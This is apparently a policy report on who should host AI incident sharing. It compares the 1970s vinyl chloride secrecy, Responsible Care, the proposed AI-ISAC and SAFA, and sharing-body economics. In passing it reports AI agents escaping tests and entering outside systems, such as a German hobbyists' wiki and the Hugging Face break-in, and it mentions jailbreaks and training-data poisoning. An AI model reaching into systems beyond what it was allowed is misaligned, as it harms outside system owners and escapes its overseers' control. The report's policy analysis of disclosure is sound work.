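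Markowitz and Rosner replied that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry, and that their own book's 300 pages of text came with 81 pages of notes. They promised in *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, published by History News Network, to put Scranton's report, their answer and the original documents online so other scholars could judge. Eight reviewers had read the manuscript, and most had discussed it with the two historians at a two-day conference. The companies' lawyers subpoenaed five of the eight. Roy Rosenzweig, vice-president for research of the American Historical Association, told The Nation that he saw no breach of the association's standards.

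Both sides were working for parties to lawsuits, so neither was disinterested. The complaint about peer review is weak, since university presses often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and it has no bearing on what the companies knew in 1973. Scranton's objection to the word "industry" is stronger, because Dow's own toxicologists had recommended a much lower limit, the committee vote was split, and one company, Goodrich, finally reported the deaths.

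Motive is the hardest part to prove. Some executives may have kept quiet mainly because they had signed a promise. Rosner and Markowitz accept that historical records are never complete and that a historian cannot be sure what somebody in a meeting was thinking. But the central facts do not depend on motive. The companies had the 250 ppm result, had agreed not to reveal it, and left it out when they briefed the officials responsible for workers' health.

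### How the promise blocked the warning

Without a promise of secrecy, the European sponsors might have told the Americans nothing until Maltoni published. Confidentiality let the American companies see the results early and act on them privately. According to minutes quoted by PBS, the manufacturers met on 30 January 1973 and discussed whether to stop selling vinyl chloride as a propellant for aerosol sprays. They noted that the market was small and the potential for liability claims was unlimited. Withdrawing would have protected future customers as well as the companies, but it would not have warned hairdressers already breathing the gas from hairspray.

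The promise also let the wrong people decide whether to give a warning. Only the European sponsors could release the results, and they did not employ the American workers. An American company that disclosed the results would have broken its promise and might have lost access to later findings. The Frontier Model Forum's published terms pose a similar risk, because none of the nine permitted uses covers warning an outsider.

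Secrecy agreements were only part of the problem, though. Goodrich had kept the bone disease quiet years before this agreement existed, and the companies worried that publicity would damage sales of PVC food packaging. Sharing Maltoni's results may even have encouraged disclosure. Soffritti and colleagues believe the results influenced Goodrich's decision to report the deaths, which is plausible because the same rare tumour had appeared in Maltoni's animals.

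A better agreement could have preserved the sharing while still allowing recipients to warn others. For example, if a finding suggested a danger to life, any recipient could have been free to inform a health agency and the people exposed after giving the source a few weeks' notice. Some sources would refuse to share on those terms. But Maltoni's sponsors were apparently willing to let him speak in Bologna five months after the Washington meeting, so they might have accepted a short confidentiality period.

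### A code to restore trust

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989 and had to adopt it to stay in the association.

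King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should organise, without setting the results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

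The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Like INPO, the association hoped that embarrassment in front of other executives would improve weak performers, but it had no inspectors to identify them. It therefore failed the discipline test for small members as well as dominant funders.

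### Who joined and what they emitted

In their 2000 study, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 association members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants. The other firms formed the comparison group.

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which federal law requires plants to report their emissions. Since a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another, they divided the weight of each release by the amount that triggers an emergency report after a spill, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They added up the scores for 246 chemicals and compared each plant's total with what they would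 expect from a plant of its size, in its branch of the industry, in the same year.

Members polluted more than expected, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, found no significant effect of membership. But it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up members' progress than that it had slowed it.

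Members improved over the decade, as the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. They may also have looked worse than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

King and Lenox explain the poor showing partly by *adverse selection*. If an association cannot keep out weak performers, those companies have the most to gain from joining, because outsiders will assume they are as responsible as the other members. Outsiders can then tell little about a company's conduct from its membership, and good companies get less credit for belonging. A related danger is *moral hazard*, in which a company makes less effort after joining because it feels less pressure from outsiders.

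The evidence for adverse selection is suggestive but incomplete. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong in 1990, but so were larger and better-known firms, which had more reputation to protect. Many had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, so they could not have joined for its label. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed in after 1990 or that clean ones left. The association's main failing may have been letting weak performers stay without improving, rather than attracting them.

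A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average fall of 4% a year across all plants. The study examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. One of its methods used conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might persuade Dow to take part, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emitted.

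That figure is probably less certain than it looks. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found no reduction on average, and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size in only some versions of the analysis. The two studies and the draft all found that the programme did not make members' pollution fall faster.

Members' plants did have fewer accidents than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001, with estimates ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year. The estimate depends heavily on how one corrects for differences between members and other firms. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, sharing good practice works best where a company would gain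 by adopting it anyway.

### Outside certification

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that American regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The association responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later cited a federal report that credited their research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

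From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited firm to audit its headquarters and plants, and renew its certificate every three years. This should have made it harder to belong without complying, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small improvement but would probably have detected a large one.

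The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and a plant could have an excellent system with modest goals. An AI host that certified developers' safety procedures might make the same mistake. Its auditors would do better to check outcomes, such as how many alerts staff ignored or how long a known flaw went unfixed.

The association also gave up some outside scrutiny during these years. It abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006, according to an article in *Environmental Ethics* by a former member who served on the panel for seven years. The former member thought self-regulation had partly succeeded, but not nearly enough to replace government rules.

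### Why AI may be different

Outside researchers can check some of an AI developer's claims much faster than anyone could check the chemical companies'. Maltoni's experiments took ten years and used more than 7,000 animals, whereas a researcher with access to a released model can try a jailbreak in an afternoon and publish it the same day. Independent researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. A secrecy agreement among developers therefore cannot suppress a danger that outsiders can find. Such an agreement matters most for unreleased models and internal tests, where, as in the vinyl chloride case, only the companies have the evidence.

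Publication also does not guarantee that the people who need the information will notice it. Maltoni spoke openly about the results in Bologna nine months before the Louisville deaths became public, but American officials did not know about them when they met the companies. A host should warn those at risk even when the information is already available somewhere.

Disclosure laws are another difference, though so far a small one. A confidentiality agreement cannot excuse a developer from filing a report that California or the European Union requires. But the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold. Companies may also omit information when asked for it, as those that met NIOSH in 1973 did when they left out Maltoni's results despite a formal request for information. Officials need a way to find out what a company has omitted, such as access to the host's records or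 protection for employees who come forward.

The chemical industry eventually became easier to study than AI is now, because its plants must publish their emissions under their own names. Without those figures, nobody could have shown that Responsible Care's members were falling behind. King and Lenox doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. It will not be possible with California's totals of AI incidents, because they are anonymous.

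The Frontier Model Forum's members scored better than other companies on their White House commitments, so the Forum does not appear to suffer from adverse selection at present. The risk would grow if it admitted many more developers based on written promises, because careless ones could join to look responsible. The Forum could avoid much of this risk by sending warnings to any developer that needs them, but limiting membership, and the right to advertise it, to companies whose conduct has been checked.

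## The proposed AI-ISAC and Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Two proposed organisations could take over some of the Frontier Model Forum's work, or do work that the Forum does not. The US government proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, are planning a self-regulatory body that they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Neither seems to have opened by early December 2026, and much about both is undecided.

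| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The US AI Action Plan calls for an AI-ISAC |
| 3 February 2026 | An official says a draft memo on the AI-ISAC is circulating, with no timeline |
| 14 July 2026 | The head of Google DeepMind proposes a US-led standards body for frontier AI |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google |
| 18 September 2026 | Chatbot subscribers bring an antitrust suit against four AI companies |
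| 24 September 2026 | The press reports SAFA's name and planned launch date |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord on AI safety |
| 4 October 2026 | President Trump announces an AI task force |
| 12 November 2026 | The task force discusses national standards for incident reports |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House says the six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December |

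### The AI-ISAC's slow start

The Action Plan gave the job of creating the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. They were to get companies in every critical infrastructure sector to share information about threats to AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector.

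AI companies would probably use the centre to exchange information about threats and to brief the government, which could then alert businesses. For example, if a developer noticed criminals using its model to build malware that spreads without human direction, it would tell the centre, which would tell federal officials, who could warn hospitals and waterworks. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, the centre will probably handle reports of incidents tied to AI systems as well as information about threats and vulnerabilities, which would bring it closer to hosting incident sharing.

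On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, who led cybersecurity work at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options was going around the agencies. The AI-ISAC had no launch date. Officials were still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, so six months after the Action Plan they had not settled who would run it.

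Andersen also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did, and to get the design right so that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". The Frontier Model Forum's channel was almost a year old by then. Parallel groups are now forming while the government decides. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and others launched after the Hugging Face break-in, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

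CISA's position has become less certain. The task force that Trump announced in October is meant to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later the agency was still missing, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who thought its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CISA already works with sharing centres such as FS-ISAC, and a new group would need time to build similar contacts.

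The task force may yet adopt the AI-ISAC or replace it. Its vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Some organisation would have to receive this information, and the AI-ISAC is an obvious candidate, but the published account of the meeting does not mention it. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse already overlaps with the AI-ISAC.

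### Who would pay for it

Officials do not appear to have said who would fund the AI-ISAC. A large federal grant seems unlikely, because the administration cancelled much of its funding for the ISAC for state and local governments in March 2025, four months before it proposed the AI-ISAC. Member dues are the usual alternative.

The centre's funding would depend on who joins. If 20 AI developers each paid about $500,000, roughly what the Frontier Model Forum's members seem to pay, the centre would have $10 million a year, a fifth of FS-ISAC's revenue. That fee would keep out most small developers, and the biggest companies would dominate the centre's funding from the start. Infrastructure operators could share the cost, but many already pay for their own sector's centre and might resent paying again for related warnings.

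A cheaper arrangement would have developers pay and let the existing sector centres join free. Each centre would pass warnings to its own members, so a hospital, for example, would not need to join a new body. Developers might object to paying for alerts that mostly benefit others, though some of those alerts would concern harm that their own models had caused or made easier.

### Is a new centre needed?

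The IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, thinks the government should use existing ISACs rather than create one for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools available to attackers, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. A sector's centre is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and helps them decide which to deal with first. The IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and it exchanges information with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. Federal agencies can already send intelligence about AI threats through these channels.

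This argument is persuasive for ordinary attacks. A hospital employee who receives a fraudulent email needs much the same advice whether a person or a model wrote it, and a second stream of alerts could overwhelm a small security team. A new centre could compete with the IT-ISAC for members and government attention, but that interest in the outcome doesn't make the argument wrong.

However, the argument covers only attackers who use AI. Someone who poisons a model's training data is attacking the AI itself, and other developers, rather than other hospitals, are best able to help. The Hugging Face break-in fits even less well, because no criminal was behind it. A centre that treats AI as an attacker's tool may not ask a developer about its failed tests, which are likely to show the earliest signs of such an incident.

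In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a dedicated US body, an AI Threat Fusion Center. A fusion centre combines information that several agencies and their partners would otherwise hold separately. Hersman begins with Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to slow the release of a model, Mythos 5, because of its potential for hacking. No sector's centre would naturally handle a case like this. No attack had occurred, but banks and power companies had reason to prepare for models with similar abilities, including ones whose developers might be less cautious. Government involvement would help because intelligence agencies may know which hostile groups are close to having such a model.

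In testimony to Congress, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, agreed with the IT-ISAC that existing channels should come first, but he meant the Forum's channel and the IT-ISAC meant its own. Neither would have been enough in July. The IT-ISAC can reach companies that might be victims, but developers don't use it to compare their models' misbehaviour. The Forum brings those developers together but has no published route to victims.

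A formal link between the two might achieve most of what a new centre would. FS-ISAC once set up a separate group for eight large banks that could keep its most sensitive work private, and the IT-ISAC could do something similar for AI developers. The developers would keep their technical discussions private, and staff would write a version of each warning that other sectors could use. The government could ask for this arrangement before it builds a new centre. If the developers refused, the case for a dedicated centre that includes officials would be stronger.

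Companies that share information through either existing or new channels would need legal protection. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, and the task force discussed how infrastructure operators could come forward without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects some sharing of information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

### A regulator run by the industry

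SAFA is more ambitious, because it would set rules for developers as well as help them communicate. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, traces the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July Hassabis suggested a US-led standards body instead of a new federal agency. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

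The three companies were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work a few days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing unnamed people, that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

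Wallstreetcn, another Chinese financial news site, summarised that article at length in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set standards for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI does some of this work now, but some members doubt that it has the resources to run increasingly complicated tests.

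The plan for incident reporting matters most to a host, but setting a reporting standard is different from receiving reports. The published accounts do not describe SAFA as collecting incidents, checking them or sending warnings. SAFA might write the rules and leave that work to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI-ISAC or the companies.

A reporting standard would still be valuable. When OpenAI kept quiet about its agents on the German wiki, it argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This argument had some merit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, and that the industry had no formal process either. Congress had not defined an incident or said who should investigate one.

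SAFA could fill the gap by specifying which events count, how soon a company must report them and whom it must tell. Whether the standard helped anyone outside the industry would depend on these details. For example, a rule requiring developers to contact the owner of any outside system within two days of discovering that their agents had entered it would have covered both Hugging Face and the wiki. A rule limited to incidents with injuries or large financial losses could have missed both. Any conflict with the national standard that the White House task force is preparing would also matter, since a developer facing two definitions might prefer the narrower one.

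### The overseer that disappeared

The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

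SAFA's founders asked for an overseer and did not get one, so it would be unfair to describe SAFA as simply a scheme to avoid regulation. But the lack of an overseer makes the comparison with FINRA misleading. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine a firm or expel it from the business and publishes its disciplinary actions. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a SAFA finding could leave and keep selling its models.

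Stan noted on 28 September that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The companies also do not appear to have announced how they would fund it. Dues would be the natural choice, since FINRA relies largely on fees from the firms it regulates. If the three founders paid equal shares and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its income, compared with a sixth for the six-member Frontier Model Forum. An endowment paid in advance would reduce that risk, because a company could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding.

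The people being considered to lead SAFA suggest its founders want it to have some standing outside the industry. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers, though the working group had not yet formally approached everyone on its list. Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and would presumably have to recuse himself when OpenAI's conduct came up.

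### The White House accord

Five days after the news about SAFA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

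The accord and SAFA would cover some of the same ground, and it is unclear how they fit together. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a public-private regulator, now support the accord, so it starts with broader support. SAFA would be more specific, since its founders want to write detailed standards and decide who is qualified to audit. It could give the accord's auditors a common method. Otherwise, each company might choose an auditor whose method suited the company.

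On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). SAFA may not exist by then, so the first auditors will probably start work without its certification. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, perhaps before SAFA has published any of its own.

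None of this creates a body to host incident sharing. The accord's main features, as reported, concern what happens inside a company. An auditor who finds an unreported break-in might tell only the client. Contracts with the new auditors could cheaply address this by requiring them to check that the company has warned anyone its models harmed.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). All three companies behind SAFA are defendants. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need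 not wait for one.

The suit is about the pace of development, not incident sharing. A warning that agents are escaping through a flaw in a package server does not limit how many models anyone sells, and it may help a competitor avoid an expensive accident. SAFA's testing standards carry more legal risk. If three leading developers agree that no model should be released until it passes certain tests, subscribers could argue that the developers have agreed to delay their products, and rivals could argue that the tests were designed to keep them out. An incident host legally separate from SAFA would have less reason to fear such claims.

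Without a federal overseer, SAFA could also be exposed to antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that an investor could not use antitrust law to challenge the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. The executive order might not have protected SAFA either, since the exchange's immunity rested on an act of Congress.

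A full antitrust exemption looks unlikely to win much expert support. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Guidance might well be enough for incident sharing. Regulators could state, for instance, that developers may exchange details of a flaw and its fix but not prices or release dates.

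### Would SAFA be better than nothing?

Supporters of self-regulation doubt that the government would do the job well. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. The concern about political control is reasonable, because an administration could use incident reports to punish a developer it disliked, and companies that expected this would report less. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is also broadly favourable to self-regulation, and calls a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though it left other questions unanswered.

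But the independence Gadinis proposes would be hard to achieve, because companies that pay for a standards body and write its first rules can shape it as thoroughly as a president could. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. Nick Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, also criticised the idea of letting labs police themselves.

Another objection is that SAFA could protect its founders from competition. Some people in the industry worry that it will become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who may have little say in the standards. The federal framework has already caused similar resentment. Officials showed it to selected companies in early August but did not let them photograph it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy. SAFA could avoid much of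 this resentment with little effort by publishing its drafts and inviting comments.

According to Wallstreetcn, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. The Forum still has no published process for carrying out its founders' promise to share information with outsiders, and three of those founders are now planning SAFA. They would be more credible if they first explained why the Forum could not do the work, or what they would change.

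SAFA still seems worth having if the realistic alternative is no standard. Employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with a published rule, even if SAFA cannot punish anyone. The danger is that legislators will treat its launch as a reason to wait, as the White House has already done by asking the industry to agree first.

### The three tests

The features that officials or press reports have described so far settle very little:

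| Test | AI-ISAC | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Would share threat information across critical infrastructure sectors | Membership undecided; Meta and many developers of open models not expected in the first round of evaluations |
| Publication | No rule announced | Would set standards for reporting incidents; no rule announced on publishing its own findings |
| Discipline | No power announced | Would certify auditors; enforcement powers not set out |

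The AI-ISAC is more likely than SAFA to admit organisations outside the AI industry, because its stated purpose is to warn them. But its remit is limited to American critical infrastructure, and if it kept strictly to that, it would have no reason to contact the moderators of a hobbyists' wiki in Germany. The draft memo could solve this by authorising staff to warn any identifiable victim. SAFA might help such victims without admitting them, if its reporting standard required developers to notify them. This is a guess, because the companies have not said who would receive incident reports.

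The government's role in the AI-ISAC could make it easier to publish warnings, because federal agencies that received one could issue a public alert without a vote by the developers' representatives. But if the centre copied FS-ISAC's rule, its staff would need the source's permission before passing anything to officials. SAFA could name members when it publishes findings against them, as FINRA does. It would need leaders whom the founding companies could not easily dismiss, and the reported candidates are well known enough to attract attention if they resigned in protest.

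The AI-ISAC will probably fail the discipline test, and perhaps it should not try to pass. ISACs have had no enforcement role since Clinton's 1998 directive, which makes it easier for companies to be candid. Nothing in the reports on the Action Plan suggests this will change. SAFA aims to influence how developers behave, so its lack of any announced penalty is a more serious weakness.

SAFA could gain some power without a new law by certifying auditors. It could require certified auditors to tell it about any serious incident that a developer had failed to report, and withdraw the certificate of any auditor who didn't. A developer that objected could still hire an uncertified auditor, unless the minimum standards due in January or its own customers required a certified one.

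## How the bodies compare on admission, publication and discipline

Six of the bodies have operated long enough to compare. The AI-ISAC and SAFA do not seem to have opened, and their planners have announced too few rules for a comparison.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes | Who may join | What it publishes | Strongest known action against a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies, probably in equal shares | One director per company | Frontier developers with a safety record | General guidance and progress updates | None |
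| FS-ISAC | Financial firms, by exposure to cyber risk | Members in the top five tiers elect the board | Regulated financial firms and their trade associations | General guidance | None |
| MS-ISAC | Member governments, with a subsidy from the non-profit that runs it | One voting member per state, county or tribe; their committee only advises | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Security advisories, after a delay | Removal of organisations that did not pay |
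| GIFCT | Technology companies | Three founders and two elected companies | Technology companies with suitable policies | Statistics, a list of emergencies, commissioned research | None; X appears to have left by choice |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities, by number of sites and reactors | Utility executives | Utilities; suppliers through a separate programme | Very little about individual plants | A letter to a utility's board condemning its senior managers |
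| US chemical association | Chemical companies | Company executives | Companies that adopt Responsible Care | Its safety codes | None by 2000 |

### Admission

None of the six has published a procedure for promptly warning outsiders put at risk by an incident. They differ more in how hard they are to join. Price matters most where potential members are numerous and poor, as MS-ISAC found when it lost about 70% of its members after introducing fees. Companies seem less sensitive to price. In the year it introduced dues, GIFCT admitted a record seven members, including 4D Hype, which describes itself as a new platform.

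GIFCT's entry criteria cover conduct that almost any company can change. An applicant can meet the criterion on technical tools just by expressing interest in using them. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, requires technical capability, which help with policies and paperwork would not give a small company.

Admitting small companies costs money even when they pay dues. GIFCT spent $1.2 million on member support in 2025, or about $31,000 for each of its 39 members. That was almost six times what it spent on incident response and its hash database combined. A host for AI incident sharing with hundreds of small members would need a kind of membership that costs less to support, perhaps one that provides warnings and a contact but no individual advice.

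### Publication

No body in the table has a published rule that lets its staff release a finding over a member's objection. How much they publish depends heavily on whose conduct is at issue. MS-ISAC's advisories cover flaws in products its members bought from someone else, and GIFCT's commissioned studies are mainly about extremists. INPO inspects its members' own operations and sends each report only to the plant's owner. The chemical association, whose members made the dangerous product, voted to weaken a safety report.

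Frontier AI developers have information about both attackers and their own failures. They can discuss Chinese companies copying their models without embarrassing one another, so the Frontier Model Forum might eventually publish as much about attackers as MS-ISAC does. This would be useful to hospitals and waterworks, but it would be weak evidence that the Forum would also publish an account of agents escaping from a member's test.

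### Discipline

Of the six bodies, only INPO is known to have pressed a member to hold its top executives responsible. It did so over Peach Bottom, a plant whose owner was not a dominant funder. GIFCT's founders did not act against X. So none of the six is known to have investigated, sanctioned or expelled a member it depended on.

MS-ISAC's removal of non-payers is little evidence of how an industry body would discipline a developer for ignoring a serious warning. Non-payment is easy to verify, and removing a member that pays nothing loses no income. Judging whether a developer ignored a serious warning is much harder, and removing the developer could lose the body its dues.

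### Why the bodies differ

A large membership makes a body harder to threaten and the source of a report harder to guess. FS-ISAC has both protections and the Frontier Model Forum has neither. However, the Forum's six members can settle a question in a single meeting, which matters if agents are attacking someone.

Unlike local governments, or most American utilities when INPO began, the companies on the boards of GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum compete directly for customers. A vote to discipline another company may therefore look self-interested even when it is right, which gives a director who expects that accusation a reason to abstain.

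Member companies also need much stronger protection or pressure to report dangers from their own products than to report dangers from outsiders.

A regulator or an insurer can supply the pressure, and INPO had help from both. Bank supervisors supply it in finance, so FS-ISAC can concentrate on sharing.

Six cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, especially as INPO had several advantages at once. Like INPO, the chemical association relied on embarrassment, but it had no inspectors or insurer to reinforce this, and its weak performers did not catch up. FS-ISAC has powerful supervisors behind it but has also shown no sign of disciplining members. These comparisons suggest that a body like INPO may need a strong regulator, but that having one is not enough to make a sharing centre work like INPO.

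Frontier AI developers most resemble the chemical companies of 1973 in that they compete hard, cause some of their most serious incidents themselves, and have no licensing regulator or mutual insurer.

### When sharing with a rival pays

Sending a warning takes time and may damage the sender's reputation, while much of the benefit goes to the recipients. Each company is therefore tempted to *free-ride*, collecting others' warnings while contributing few of its own. Suppose six developers' models share a flaw that would cost $100,000 to find. If each developer expects another to find it and warn the rest, all six may wait. In a 2003 economic analysis, Gordon and colleagues identified a related danger, that companies that share security information may spend too little on their own security.

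Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about ISACs. They modelled two companies that sell similar but not identical products. Each company first decides how much to invest in security, *t*, and what fraction of its security information to share, *s*, where 0 is nothing and 1 is everything. Both then set their prices. In slightly simplified notation, company 1's sales are:

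q₁ = a₁ − bp₁ + cp₂ + B₁

Here a₁ is the company's initial demand, and p₁ and p₂ are the two companies' prices. The number *b* measures how strongly a company's own price puts buyers off, and *c* measures how many buyers it gains when its rival raises prices. B₁ is the effect of security on demand:

B₁ = t₁ − kt₂ + dt₂s₂ − g₁

Company 1 gains customers by investing in its own security (t₁) and loses some when its rival invests (kt₂). It also gains from what the rival shares (dt₂s₂), because customers trust it more when they know the two are cooperating. This gain depends on the rival's investment as well as its openness, since a company that has spent little on security has little useful information to share. The *leakage cost*, g₁, is the business that company 1 loses because information about its own breaches may get out, and it rises as company 1 shares more.

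It may seem odd that company 1 would share anything, since the immediate benefit goes to company 2. The reason is that company 2, with stronger demand, can charge more, and company 1 can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the leakage cost depends only on the company's own sharing and equals Ls². For a given level of investment, the most profitable amount to share is then:

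s = cdt ÷ 4bL

With the invented values b = 1, c = 0.5, d = 0.8, t = 1 and L = 0.5, each company shares 20% of its information. If buyers switch more readily, so that c = 0.8, the figure rises to 32%. If c stays at 0.5 but leaks are twice as costly, it falls to 10%.

In the full model, Gal-Or and Ghose found that companies share more when their products are closer substitutes and when the companies are larger. When one company shares or invests more, its rival does more of both. If one company commits first, both share more than they would if they decided at the same time. This fits the recollection from FS-ISAC's early days that banks shared more once they saw who else was sharing.

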